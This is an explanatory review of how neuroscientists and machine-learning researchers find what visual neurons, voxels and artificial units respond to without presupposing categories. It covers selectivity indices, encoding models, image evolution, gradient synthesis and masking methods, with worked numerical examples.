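# Finding out what neural units respond to without assuming categories

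## What does it mean to study a unit without assuming categories?

A visual system, in an animal's brain or in a computer, consists of many small parts that each respond more strongly to some images than to others. Neuroscientists have learned much of what they know about the higher stages of vision by working out which images those are, and they usually describe them by category. The macaque's temporal lobe contains neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects. The fusiform face area in the human brain is named for responding the same way, and other patches are named for bodies, places and written words. People who study artificial neural networks also talk about dog detectors and car detectors.

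This kind of description can only name a category that someone thought to test. Newer methods start from the responses and look for whatever produces them. Some search for the images that a unit responds to most strongly, some mark the regions of an image that affect the response, some generate descriptions in words, and some break the responses of many units into shared components. Whether these methods avoid assuming categories depends on details that are easy to miss, starting with what is measured.

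### Kinds of unit

A *unit* is anything whose responses a researcher sets out to describe. Its *selectivity* is the pattern of stronger and weaker responses it gives to different inputs.

The easiest unit to study is an artificial neuron. It is one number that a network computes from an image, and it is normally the same each time for the same image. Nobody has complete access to a brain, but in an artificial network, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, an experimenter can read every unit at once, on any input, and see all the connection weights.

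A biological neuron emits brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and researchers usually measure its response by counting the spikes in a short window after an image appears. Kreiman (2019), in *What do neurons really want?*, uses this measure for simplicity but acknowledges that the precise timing of spikes, or their absence, may also carry information. To record a single neuron, the experimenter has to separate its spikes from those of its neighbours. Otherwise, the electrode contact records the combined spikes of several nearby cells, and the unit is called a multi-unit site. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, recorded such sites in macaques using probes with 16 contacts. The animals saw each of 475 pictures of a computer-generated monkey eight times, for a fifth of a second each time.

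Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Its unit is the voxel, the smallest volume the scanner resolves. The Natural Scenes Dataset is a large public collection of fMRI scans from eight people, who each saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions, for three seconds at a time. Its voxels are 1.8 mm on a side, and each pools a very large number of neurons. If a voxel responds to both faces and hands, it may contain some neurons for each or neurons that respond to both, and we cannot tell which from the voxel's response alone.

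### Localizers and the selectivity index

A unit is *category-selective* if it responds more on average to one category of images than to others. The standard way to find one is to choose the categories first, then compare the unit's responses to them. In human fMRI, this experiment is called a *localizer*. The localizer for the Natural Scenes Dataset showed greyscale pictures from ten categories, grouped into faces, bodies, places, characters and objects, in six five-minute runs. A statistical test then compares each voxel's response to one group with its response to the rest. The voxels that pass the test for faces and lie in the expected part of the brain make up the fusiform face area, so its size depends on the test's threshold. van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, required a t-value above 2. Khosla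 and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, used a threshold of 0 on the same dataset, so their regions overlap substantially.

Studies of monkeys often add a second stage. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (2021) used fMRI to find regions that respond more to faces than to bodies and fruits, then lowered electrodes into those regions and kept the 173 neurons that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to bodies and fruits.

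Researchers often put such a criterion in the form of a selectivity index,

(A − B) / (A + B),

where A and B are the mean responses to the two categories, usually counted from the unit's resting level. Equal responses give 0, no response at all to the second category gives 1, and a response to A twice as strong as that to B gives 1/3. That last value is a common cut-off; *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* (2020) applies it to artificial units.

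Now take an invented unit that gives 10 spikes to anything round and 2 to anything else. Nothing but roundness affects it. An experimenter shows it a set of faces, 90% of them round, and a set of objects, 20% of them round. The means are

A = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

B = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

and the index is 5.6 / 12.8, or 0.44. The unit clears the cut-off and goes down as face-selective. As a statement about averages this is perfectly correct, since the unit does respond more to these faces than to these objects. The mistake would be to conclude that it responds to faces as such.

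Changing the statistic does not help. A common alternative, d′, divides the difference between the two means by the typical spread of responses within a category (the square root of the average of the two variances). Without trial-to-trial noise, the roundness unit has a d′ of about 2.0. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* (2025) reports average d′ values for faces ranging from 1.46 to 3.71 across four electrode arrays in macaque face patches. The image sets differ, so the comparison is loose, but the invented unit's d′ falls within that range.

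Changing the objects does help. If every object had been round, B would have been 10 and the index about −0.04. *The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding* (2018) used search images of 16 faces and 16 other things chosen for their round shape, such as an orange and a closed fist. *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency* (He, Hung and Cheung, 2020) varied shape within each category by showing people round and elongated animals and round and elongated tools. But each of these controls addresses only one rival feature, which the experimenter must think of beforehand.

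The cut-off is also a convention. In *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* (2026), a neuron counts as face-selective if its response to faces is at least 130% of its response to houses, an index of only 0.13. *Distinct attentional characteristics of neurons with visual feature coding* (2025) uses the same rule and labels some units "non–category selective." Faces and houses were the only categories compared, so a neuron that responded only to hands could end up in that group.

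Kreiman trained a small network to sort photographs into six classes: biological cells, Labradors, fire ants, sports cars, roses and ice. He then showed it pictures of faces and houses, which it had not been trained to distinguish. The output unit for sports cars responded clearly more strongly to the faces than to the houses. Anyone who had tested the unit with only those two categories would have reported a face unit, although its mean response to sports cars was about ten times its mean response to faces (4.59 against 0.47).

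Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, call the underlying fault selective sampling and show it with real scans. They plotted a face-selective region's response to nine face concepts and nine object concepts, and the result looked like two separate groups. When they plotted all 720 concepts in the dataset in order of response, they got one smooth, skewed curve with no step, and animals and body parts were among the top ten alongside faces. This undermines the inference from a gap between two hand-picked groups to a boundary in the brain. Ritchie and colleagues still accept the localizer's results as robust, and faces may still matter to the region, since pictures of animals tend to have faces in them. Researchers still disagree about whether such regions respond to the category or to visual features common in it.

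### The circular difficulty

Showing more images cannot fully solve this problem, because there are far too many to try them all. Kreiman counts about 10^3,010 possible pictures in a patch of 100 by 100 black-or-white pixels, and about 10^24,082 with 256 shades of grey. Experimenters therefore have to choose which images to show, and Khosla and Wehbe describe a "circular difficulty" in doing so: one must show an area the best stimulus to learn what it encodes, but one must already know what it encodes to pick that stimulus.

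Investigators have sometimes discovered by luck a preference they had not thought to test. By David Hubel's account, he and Torsten Wiesel were pushing a slide into a projector when they happened to discover that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges of a particular orientation. Investigators discovered neurons that respond to faces when one of them walked past the monkey. Stimuli that worked once are a sensible first guess for the next study, so investigators have gone on to use bars and gratings in essentially every species and every visual area. Kreiman concludes that nobody knows whether any of the preferences found in this way are optimal. Some image that no one has tried might make the same neurons respond more strongly.

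### Three places where categories can enter

Categories can enter a study through the choice of images, the model that predicts the responses, or the wording of the final description. Khosla and Wehbe distinguish the first two. In a localizer, the hypothesis is in the choice of images. If researchers instead collect responses to a broad range of photographs and fit a model afterwards, the hypothesis is in the model. If that model is a network already trained on a task, such as naming objects, the task is the hypothesis. The wording needs separate attention because researchers can fit a model that assumes no categories and still choose its description from a list of them.

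Khosla and Wehbe started from a network with random weights and trained it only to reproduce fMRI responses, so no category labels went into the model. Their images and vocabulary were less neutral. The images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked 80 kinds of object. Removing every picture with a person in it left 17,325 of the 35,000 training images, so about half the set showed people. Such a set is much better suited to revealing responses to faces and bodies than responses to something rare. The words used to describe the responses came from a fixed dictionary of 335 object classes, 1,452 object parts and 25 materials. The dictionary had no separate entry for faces, so the best match for the fusiform face area was "head".

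The choice of which voxels to model also depended on categories, through the localizer's images. Khosla and Wehbe recognised this and repeated the analysis on 28,910 voxels from the higher ventral visual cortex, the underside of the visual brain, without selecting any region by category.

Lappe and colleagues use categories at some stages of their study but not others. They chose images of monkey bodies and objects because they wanted to know why some objects excite body-selective neurons. Their model uses a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into named classes. The output is a pair of pictures, one of an object and one of a body, with the relevant parts highlighted, and it has no words until a person looks at it and writes "limb" or "tail". According to Ritchie and colleagues, categories often re-enter otherwise data-driven studies at this last stage, when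 researchers interpret graded responses as confirmation of regions they already had names for.

A method can still be useful despite these problems. For example, a network trained on named classes may well contain features that correspond to no name. But a claim that a category emerged unprompted is only as well supported as the weakest of the three points.

### Encoding models

No animal or volunteer can view millions of images, so most of these methods test a model of the unit instead. This *encoding model* is fitted to predict the unit's response to an image, and researchers can then run it on as many images as they like. Tests on the model are called *in silico* tests.

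The usual model has two parts. A network f takes the image x and turns it into a list of numbers, a = f(x). These are the *latent features*. A second list of numbers, w, the *readout*, holds one weight for each feature. The predicted response is the dot product of the two lists:

ŷ = ⟨a, w⟩ = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_c w_c

with c the number of features. Fitting the readout means adjusting w until the predictions come close to the recorded responses. A large positive weight means that more of that feature raises the prediction sharply. A weight of zero means that the feature makes no difference, and anyone trying to explain the unit can ignore it, provided, as Lappe and colleagues add, that the model fits perfectly.

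The roundness unit fits this scheme if the first feature is 1 for round images and 0 otherwise, the second is the reverse, and the third is 1 for images that contain eyes and 0 otherwise. The weights w = (10, 2, 0) then predict every response exactly. The zero weight means that eyes have no effect, which the selectivity index could not show. This conclusion requires images in which roundness and eyes do not always occur together. If every face had been round with eyes and every object angular without them, a readout that relied on eyes would have predicted the responses equally well, so a poor choice of images can undermine even a model that contains no categories.

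Studies also differ in how they obtain f. Lappe and colleagues kept their pretrained network fixed and learned only the readout. Khosla and Wehbe trained f and the readout together from the brain data, producing a *response-optimised* network. This takes a lot of data. To reduce the amount needed, they shared f across four people and split each voxel's readout into a map of where in the image the voxel is sensitive (28 by 28 positions) and a list of which features it is sensitive to (384 features). The split readout needs 1,168 numbers per voxel, compared with 301,056 for a separate weight for every feature at every position.

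### The noise ceiling

A neuron or voxel responds differently when the same image is shown twice. A model whose only input is the image must make the same prediction both times, so it cannot match both responses. The *noise ceiling* is the highest prediction accuracy possible given this variation.

Khosla and Wehbe compute it for each voxel from three showings of each image. They rescale the responses so that their total variance is 1. The variance between showings of the same image, averaged over images, is the noise, and the remainder, 1 minus the noise, is the signal. Since the model has to predict the mean of three showings, only a third of the noise variance counts:

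ceiling = √( signal / (signal + noise/3) )

Suppose the noise is 0.6 and the signal 0.4. The ceiling is then √(0.4/0.6), about 0.82, and a model whose predictions correlate at 0.53 with the measured responses has reached 65% of it. "Noise" here includes anything that changes between showings, such as the person's attention, and some of that may matter a good deal to the brain. An artificial neuron that always gives the same output to the same image has a ceiling of 1.

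Khosla and Wehbe also report a median of roughly 65%, with the middle half of their voxels between 52% and 77%. They count their models among the most precise for these regions, and the accuracy matches that of a standard network trained to classify objects. But the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, and 0.65 squared is about 0.42, so more than half of the repeatable variation in a typical voxel is still unexplained. The match with the object-trained network also shows that two models built on quite different principles can predict a voxel about equally well, so the score alone does not identify which one has the right features.

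Any later analysis that uses the model inherits its errors. A search finds the image with the highest predicted response, a map of important regions shows which parts of an image affect the prediction, and a verbal description describes the model's behaviour rather than the unit's. If the real unit depends on a feature that the model does not compute, no later step can recover that feature. Researchers therefore leave out the units they predict worst, though their cutoffs differ. Khosla and Wehbe analysed voxels with a correlation above 0.1 between predicted and measured responses. Lappe and colleagues required more than 0.4 on objects for the examples they display.

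Even above that line, Lappe and colleagues found objects that strongly excited a recording site, although the method detected no feature these objects shared with any of the bodies that excited the site most. They suggest that the neurons may respond to something that none of the monkey pictures contained, or that the model may have failed to capture what the neurons respond to.

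## Can a unit's preferred image be found by search?

Experimenters searched for neurons' preferred images long before they had models to test images on. In the 1980s and 1990s, Keiji Tanaka and his colleagues used what became known as the reduction method to study neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage in the brain's processing of objects for recognition. They showed a neuron dozens of objects and picked the one that made it fire most. They then simplified its image one step at a time, for instance by removing the colour or replacing the outline with a plain ellipse, and kept each change that left the response as strong as before. When they could simplify no further, they called what was left the neuron's critical feature. It was often a moderately complex shape rather than a recognisable object.

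The reduction method can remove a misleading category, but it cannot find features that the starting object lacked, and the experimenter decides which simplifications to try. Other researchers distorted effective images instead of simplifying them. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* that neurons often responded even better to the distorted versions. The originals were therefore not the neurons' *preferred images*, which are images that drive a unit more strongly than almost all others.

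Starting from random noise avoids having to choose an object. The experimenter shows a rapid series of noise images and averages the ones that came just before a spike. According to Kreiman, this works for the retina and to some extent for the primary visual cortex (V1), but not for higher areas. Noise images almost never contain the right combination of features for a neuron that responds only to several features together.

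Charles Connor's group instead used each response to decide which image to show next. Xiao (2023), in *Seeing Context*, describes how Carlson and colleagues did this in 2011 in V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway. They varied the position and curvature of a contour on a silhouette, and searches from different random starting points arrived at the same features. But the search could only produce silhouettes, so if a neuron preferred faces, it would have returned the best silhouette without revealing that a better image existed.

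### Closed-loop search on a living neuron

Ponce and colleagues therefore needed a much larger range of images to search. They used a *generator*, a neural network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, the image's *code*, into a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Its makers had trained it on more than a million ImageNet photographs to reconstruct each photograph from the activity it causes in a late layer of a classifying network. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) explains that the generator suits a search because codes that match no photograph still produce pictures, including a vast number of combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures that need not resemble any object.

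The search uses a genetic algorithm, which breeds codes much as a farmer breeds livestock. One generation works as follows:

1. The generator turns 40 codes into 40 images. In the first generation, these are random grey textures.
2. The monkey looks at a fixed spot while each image appears for a tenth of a second, covering the part of the visual field to which the neuron responds.
3. Each code's score is the neuron's firing rate from 70 to 200 milliseconds after the image appears, minus its rate in the first 60 milliseconds, when the image has not yet had time to affect it.
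4. The 10 codes with the highest scores go into the next generation unchanged.
5. The algorithm makes 30 new codes, each from two parents that contribute unevenly (75% and 25%). Every number in a new code then has a 25% chance of a random change.

Codes with high scores are more likely to become parents. If zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which code i beats the average of its generation, its chance of selection is

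pᵢ = exp(0.5 zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(0.5 zⱼ).

A code that scores two standard deviations above average is about 2.7 (e) times as likely to become a parent as an average one. The process runs for up to 250 generations, which takes one to three hours. In each generation, the monkey also sees 40 fixed reference images, such as faces, body parts and places, interspersed with the evolving images. If the neuron simply became more excitable during the session, its response to the reference images would rise too.

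This procedure requires no category or knowledge of how the neuron is wired, but it does leave accidental features in the final picture. For example, the invented unit responds only to roundness. Once every image in the generation is round, all the scores are equal, so they don't favour any particular colour or texture. The colours and textures in the final picture are therefore accidents of the search. Repeating the search from the beginning helps to identify them, because only the roundness should come back every time.

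Ponce and colleagues first tried the method where they could check the answer. They evolved images for 100 artificial neurons in each of four layers of a classifying network, and most of these images activated their unit more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs did. The best evolved image for the network's "honeycomb" unit activated it about 1.4 times as strongly as the best photograph. Xiao describes this image as having features of both honeycombs and bees without being recognisable as either. Ponce and colleagues also recorded from four sites in V1, where neurons respond to edges of a particular orientation. The orientations in the evolved images correlated at 0.59 with the orientation preferences they had measured separately with gratings, compared with 0.01 after shuffling.

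They then ran 46 experiments in the IT of six monkeys. The response to the evolving images changed significantly in 45 of them, with average rises of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the animal, while responses to the reference images stayed about the same or fell slightly. Responses to the best evolved image and the best natural image differed reliably in 25 experiments, and the evolved image drew the stronger response in 24 of these. The other 21 experiments showed no reliable difference.

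For one neuron, the search produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots, and did so again on other days. When Ponce and colleagues showed the neuron 2,550 natural images, those it responded to most strongly included monkeys' heads and torsos, which roughly agrees with the search. For other sites, the evolved images fit no clear semantic category. One site's evolved image was a small black square. The photographs it responded to most strongly were of man-made objects, and Xiao notes that all of them contained solid black blocks, which one could easily have dismissed as incidental. In a monkey whose recording sites mostly preferred places, the photographs closest to the evolved images had labels such as "espresso maker", "whiskey jug" and "rock beauty" (a fish), and they had long contours in common. Even for neurons that respond strongly to faces, volunteers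 rated the evolved images as much less face-like than photographs of faces.

To test whether an evolved image could help predict a neuron's responses to other pictures, Ponce and colleagues used the features of a classifying network to measure how similar photographs were to it. They then showed the neurons the 10 most similar photographs, 10 from the middle and the 10 least similar. The most similar photographs drove the neurons more strongly than the others, though less strongly than the evolved images did. The evolved image therefore gave some information about how the neuron would respond to pictures that its own responses had not shaped.

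### Gradient ascent on a model

A genetic algorithm needs thousands of presentations because each one yields only a score. With an artificial neuron or an encoding model, a researcher can also calculate how the response would change if any pixel became slightly brighter. These rates of change, one per pixel, form the gradient. *Activation maximisation* starts from a random image and repeatedly moves every pixel in the direction that raises the response:

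x ← x + η ∇ₓ f(x)

where x is the image, f(x) the unit's response, ∇ₓ f(x) the gradient and η a small step size. *Characterization of deep neural network features by decodability from human brain activity* gives this procedure for units in artificial networks.

Activation maximisation needs a response that changes smoothly, which most artificial networks provide. It fails on the roundness unit, whose response jumps from 2 to 10 and is flat everywhere else. The gradient is therefore almost always zero, so the search never changes the image.

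A simpler problem arises with a unit that just multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, f(x) = w·x. Its gradient is w for every image, so the pixels would grow for ever. The researcher has to add a restriction, called a *regulariser*, and the choice determines the picture. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.01. If the only rule is that pixels must lie between 0 and 1, both end up at 1, and the picture gives no sign that one matters 90 times as much. If the researcher instead subtracts a penalty for large pixel values and maximises

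w·x − (λ/2)|x|²,

the gradient is w − λx, which is zero when x = w/λ. The first pixel is now 90 times as far from zero as the second. The unit is the same in both cases, but the preferred images look quite different. Ponce and colleagues ran into the first version when they worked out the ideal images for units in the first layer of their network. Every pixel was saturated, so they had to fade the unimportant ones to make the pictures informative.

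In deeper networks, unrestricted ascent tends to produce fine speckle that looks like noise to people but activates the unit enormously. Researchers discourage this by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, by shifting the image slightly at random between steps so that only patterns that survive the shift can build up, or by putting a generator G in front of the unit. In the last case, the search changes the code z instead of the pixels:

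z ← z + η ∇_z f(G(z))

and every image along the way is one that the generator can draw.

Researchers can't calculate the gradient of a living neuron because, as Xiao explains, they would need to know every connection, and its strength, between the retina and that neuron. They use the gradient of an encoding model instead. Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2017), in *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images*, did this for neurons in macaque V1. They began with noise and adjusted the pixels until the predicted firing rate reached a chosen level, from low to high within the neuron's usual range. This produced the familiar edges or spots with contrasting surrounds for some neurons, and textures spread over the whole image for others. Kindel and colleagues took the textures as evidence of previously unknown cell types. But they had trained and tested the model on only 270 photographs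 and did not show the new images to the neurons, so the textures may be a product of the model.

### Showing synthesised images to real neurons

The obvious check is to show the image to the neuron the model was built from. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) describes the full procedure, called an inception loop. Researchers record neurons' responses to natural images (5,100 in this case), train a network to predict those responses, use the network to synthesise new images, and show these to the same neurons.

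Edgar Walker, Fabian Sinz and colleagues introduced the inception loop in mouse V1 in 2019. Many of the images they synthesised had more complicated shapes than the small patch of parallel stripes that the textbook account of V1 predicts, and these images drove the neurons better than the control images did. In the same year, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo synthesised images that pushed the firing of sites in macaque V4 above the highest level that natural images had produced. They could also raise the activity of a chosen site while holding others down, though imperfectly. In both studies, the models of the neurons made useful predictions about images unlike any in their training data.

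Models can also fail badly on synthesised images. Xiao fitted encoding models to IT neurons using natural images, and the models accurately predicted responses to other natural images. He then synthesised images from the models using no regulariser, random shifts, or the generator that Ponce and colleagues had used. For the images made without a regulariser, the models sometimes predicted more than 1,000 spikes per second, which is physiologically implausible and five times the highest response he had observed. These images produced the weakest real responses of all the synthesised ones. Random shifts helped, and images from the generator produced responses about as strong as those to the best natural images. The evolved images produced even stronger responses, which the models had underestimated.

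Xiao then worked with Bashivan on a larger comparison in IT, with 50 sessions in two monkeys. Each method received the same number of trials on the same neuron. They scored the results with a measure that Bashivan and colleagues had introduced, called stretch:

stretch = (response to synthesised image − best response to a reference image) / best response to a reference image.

Stretch is the percentage by which a unit's response to the synthesised image exceeds its response to the best reference image. If the reference image gives 50 spikes per second and the synthesised one 60, the stretch is 20%. Evolution achieved a positive stretch in 14 of the 50 sessions. The model-based method could be used in only 37 sessions, because the model predicted responses too poorly in the other 13, and it achieved a positive stretch in 3. The evolved image drew a stronger response than the model's image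 in 22 of those 37 sessions.

These results are much less impressive than those from V4, and for evolution they are also weaker than in the earlier 46 experiments. This may be partly because current models describe IT neurons less well. The reference images matter too, since a better set of photographs is harder for a synthesised image to beat. The claim "stronger than any natural image" applies only to the natural images in the comparison set.

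### Screening photographs for both extremes

Researchers can also use a model to search existing photographs. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4 while the animals viewed 7,500 to 15,000 different images per session. They fitted an encoding model, or "digital twin", to each neuron and kept the models whose predictions correlated at more than 0.4 with the neuron's average response to new images. This left 443 neurons in V1 but only 205 in V4. They then ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the models and sorted them by predicted response. Showing the monkeys the whole collection once, at the recording rate of 15 images per 2.1-second trial, would have taken about 47 hours of unbroken fixation.

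Sorting the photographs shows the whole range of responses, including the weak ones, which a search for the preferred image ignores. Karantzas and colleagues found that some neurons respond strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest, while others respond in a graded way to most images. They measured this with skewness, which is high when a few responses are far larger than the others. The neurons form a continuum, but they used a skewness of 2.0 to separate the two kinds. The less skewed neurons tended to fire more even when the monkey looked at a blank grey screen.

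That resting activity makes the least-activating images useful. Suppose one neuron fires 1 spike per second at rest and another fires 20, and both reach 60 for the same curved edge. Many images will leave the first neuron near zero, so its least-activating image could be almost anything. If fine stripes bring the second neuron down to 3, they must be suppressing it. Searching only for preferred images would miss this difference between the two neurons.

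Many of the less skewed neurons in V1 and V4 had one specific set of features that raised their firing and another that lowered it, and their responses changed roughly in proportion as images moved from one set to the other. Karantzas and colleagues found the same pattern in mice. The data released with *Dual-feature selectivity* also include most and least exciting images that the team synthesised by gradient for each neuron, so the finding does not depend on photographs alone. It is less clear what produces the suppression. A reviewer of *Dual-feature selectivity* objected that "it remains unclear what exactly these axes are and how they arise." In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) have since used the 15 most-activating and 15 least-activating photographs for each neuron to produce verbal descriptions, though they tested the descriptions only on the digital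 twins.

Screening photographs avoids the speckle and odd textures that synthesis can introduce, but it can only find what someone has photographed. Things that occur together in the world also occur together in the results. If a neuron responds to a dark spot on a pale background, its top photographs may all show eyes, usually within faces.

### A peak is not a tuning curve

Even a perfect preferred image is a single point. It does not reveal how quickly the response falls as the image changes, or which changes matter. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured this directly. After a search had finished at a code z*, they moved away from it in a straight line along a direction v and recorded

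r(α) = f(G(z* + αv))

at nine points along the line: the end point itself and four on either side. They repeated this for 10 to 20 directions in each of 55 experiments, and chose the steps so that the image changed by similar amounts along each direction.

Where the search had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the directions that affected the neuron gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a steadily rising ramp. Where the search had gone less well, 25% gave bell-shaped curves and 36% gave ramps. On this evidence, the same neuron may show either shape, depending on how close the tested images are to its peak, although researchers have sometimes treated the two shapes as rival accounts of what neurons do. A ramp can mean that the search stopped before reaching the peak.

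When an experimenter moves, enlarges or rotates a set of images, the order in which they excite an IT neuron, from most to least, usually stays the same. Ponce and colleagues had already found that this order held less well for evolved images, which are near the peak of the neuron's response, than for natural ones. A researcher who measured this tolerance only at the preferred image would therefore underestimate it for ordinary pictures.

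A unit's response may also have several peaks. For example, the response might be the larger of two scores, one for resemblance to a red disc and one for resemblance to vertical stripes. If the starting image looks slightly more like stripes, gradient ascent will strengthen the stripes and never produce a disc. A genetic algorithm starts from a wider range of images, but it also tends to settle on one solution. Running the search many times makes finding both peaks more likely but can't rule out a third.

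In Xiao's experiments, a neuron sometimes responded about equally to visibly different images found by evolution, by model-based synthesis and among the photographs. Ponce and colleagues doubt that a neuron must have a single best image. Some neurons in early visual areas respond equally to the same pattern in different positions, and later neurons could combine their inputs in a similar way, responding when any one of several is active.

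Images that look different may still share the feature that a site responds to. Wang and Ponce tested this by running two searches at once on the same site, each with a different generator. For one site in posterior IT, one generator produced a brown curved surface and the other produced a bird on grass. The site responded about equally to both, and the curve of the surface also appeared in the bird's neck. Across all the sites, the parts of the two images that best predicted the response were more alike when the images came from the same site than when they came from different sites. Wang and Ponce conclude that neurons respond to local features that can appear in many kinds of object. They think this is more likely than neurons responding to several unrelated things.

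The evidence supports this, but only weakly. The median correlation was just 0.13 for the same site, compared with 0.004 for different sites, so some neurons may well have more than one unrelated preference. The two kinds of image also differed in timing. In posterior IT, images with objects in them produced the stronger response from about 110 milliseconds onwards, and the other images did before that. The search averages the response over this whole period, so it treats the two as equivalent.

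### What the generator can draw

Wang and Ponce chose their two generators because they draw different things. DeePSim, the one from the earlier experiments, tends to produce textures and fragments with no coherent object. BigGAN produces realistic pictures centred on an object. They counted a search as successful if it significantly raised the firing rate:

| Area | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
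|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

If Wang and Ponce had used only BigGAN, they would have found no preferred images in V1, the best-understood part of the visual cortex. In posterior IT, they would have found images of birds and other objects, and might well have concluded that the neurons were selective for those objects. But DeePSim also succeeded at many of the same sites, which shows that a whole object is not necessary. The two networks differ in architecture and training as well as in the images they produce, and Wang and Ponce acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference matters most.

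Categories can enter a search through the generator, even when no one has chosen images by hand. Half of a BigGAN code specifies a position among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a search begins with something like an animal or a vehicle and moves between classes. DeePSim takes no class input, but it was trained to generate images from the features of a network that classifies the same classes. Xiao gives some reason to think that this matters less than one might fear. In tests first published in *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020), he compared a generator trained on ImageNet with one trained on photographs of places. Searches with either generator found strongly activating images almost equally well for networks trained on either collection. However, the tests used artificial units and measured only how strongly the images activated them, so the images could still have differed in what they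 showed.

A generator can also add features of its own to the images. In the experiments by Ponce and colleagues, some images contained the same patch to the right of centre, which they traced to a fault in the generator's training. The patch appeared for different neurons and even in simulations. Repeating a search with the same generator would not expose this kind of error, because the patch would recur just as a real preference would. A different generator might expose it, which is why Wang and Ponce recommend using several.

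Removing the generator avoids these biases but exposes the search to errors in the model of the unit. An artificial neuron avoids this problem because f is the unit itself. A speckled image that activates it strongly therefore shows how the unit behaves, although perhaps not how it behaves on photographs. For a brain cell, f is only a fitted approximation, and an unrestricted search finds images whose responses f overestimates. Among all the synthesised images, those for which Xiao's models predicted the strongest responses produced the weakest real ones. Some restriction is therefore hard to avoid when the search runs on a model of a neuron. But a restricted search will never find a preferred image that the restriction excludes, and its result will look no different from that of a search that has found the best possible image.

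## Which part of an image drives the response?

A preferred image usually contains much that the unit ignores, and looking at more such images may not show which parts matter. Researchers therefore also study single images, either by hiding parts of the image and recording the response or by using a model of the unit to calculate how much each part contributes. The result is usually an *attribution map*, which uses brightness or colour to show each part's contribution.

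### Hiding parts of the image

The simplest test covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the response falls. It goes wrong when the image contains more than one thing that the unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds fully whenever an image contains an eye. If a portrait shows two eyes, covering either one leaves the response unchanged, so a map of the drops in response is blank at both.

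Gosselin and Schyns's Bubbles method avoids this by hiding most of the image at once. *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition* describes a version for rats trained to tell two objects apart. An opaque mask with several round, semi-transparent openings covered the object, so the rats could identify it only if the features they relied on showed through. To study a neuron, the experimenter records its firing rate instead of the animal's choice. The openings move randomly between trials, and the map shows how much stronger the average response was when each point in the image was visible.

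Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes per second when a monkey's leg is visible and 4 when it isn't, and the leg is visible on a quarter of the trials. The difference at the leg is 20 − 4 = 16. The tail's visibility is independent of the leg's, so the average response is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4 = 8 whether or not the tail is visible, and the difference at the tail is 0.

*Stimulus features coded by single neurons of a macaque body category selective patch* (Popivanov, Schyns and Vogels, 2016) applied this kind of analysis to neurons in the middle body patch, a region of the macaque temporal lobe that responds more to bodies than to objects. According to Vogels's summary in *More than the face*, the neurons responded to limbs, curved boundaries and parts of the torso, but rarely to whole bodies. An effective part on its own could drive a neuron as strongly as the whole body. Some of these parts also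 occur in objects, such as the "leg" of a pair of pliers, which explains why the neurons responded to those objects.

A Bubbles map does not show how the parts combine. Suppose two units both depend on an eye and on the outline of a head, each visible on a quarter of trials, independently. The first fires 20 spikes per second only if both are visible, and the second fires 20 if either is. The map has a value of 5 at both parts for the first unit and 15 at both for the second. The two maps have the same shape, although only the first unit needs both parts. To tell the units apart, the experimenter has to look separately at the trials on which both parts were visible, which are only one in sixteen. Vogels therefore does not rule out that single neurons in the middle body patch are sensitive to how body parts are arranged, though he knows of no evidence that they are.

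Swapping parts between images tests more directly whether neurons respond to combinations of features. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, the experimenters made realistic pictures of macaques with the eyes, mouth, head and body swapped between individuals. If a neuron responds to a combination, the effect of changing the eyes should depend on which head they are in. The neurons mostly responded to individual features, with very little selectivity for combinations. The experimenters had not expected this, because the anterior face patches are thought to represent the identity of a face.

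Fragment tests are also limited by the starting picture, since a picture of a body can only provide parts of a body. Kalfas, Kumar and Vogels (2017), in *Shape Selectivity of Middle Superior Temporal Sulcus Body Patch Neurons*, instead selected and modified abstract shapes according to each neuron's responses. People rated 40% of the shapes that produced the strongest responses as animal-like, but for many neurons the most effective shape did not look like a body. A neuron that responds to a leg may therefore be responding to a shape that legs happen to have.

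### Gradients and integrated gradients

Each Bubbles map takes many trials on one image, so an experimenter can make only a few per neuron. With an encoding model, a researcher can make maps for any number of images. These maps usually start from the gradient of the model's predicted response with respect to the pixels. An attribution map displays the gradient's value at each pixel instead of using it to alter the image, as gradient ascent does.

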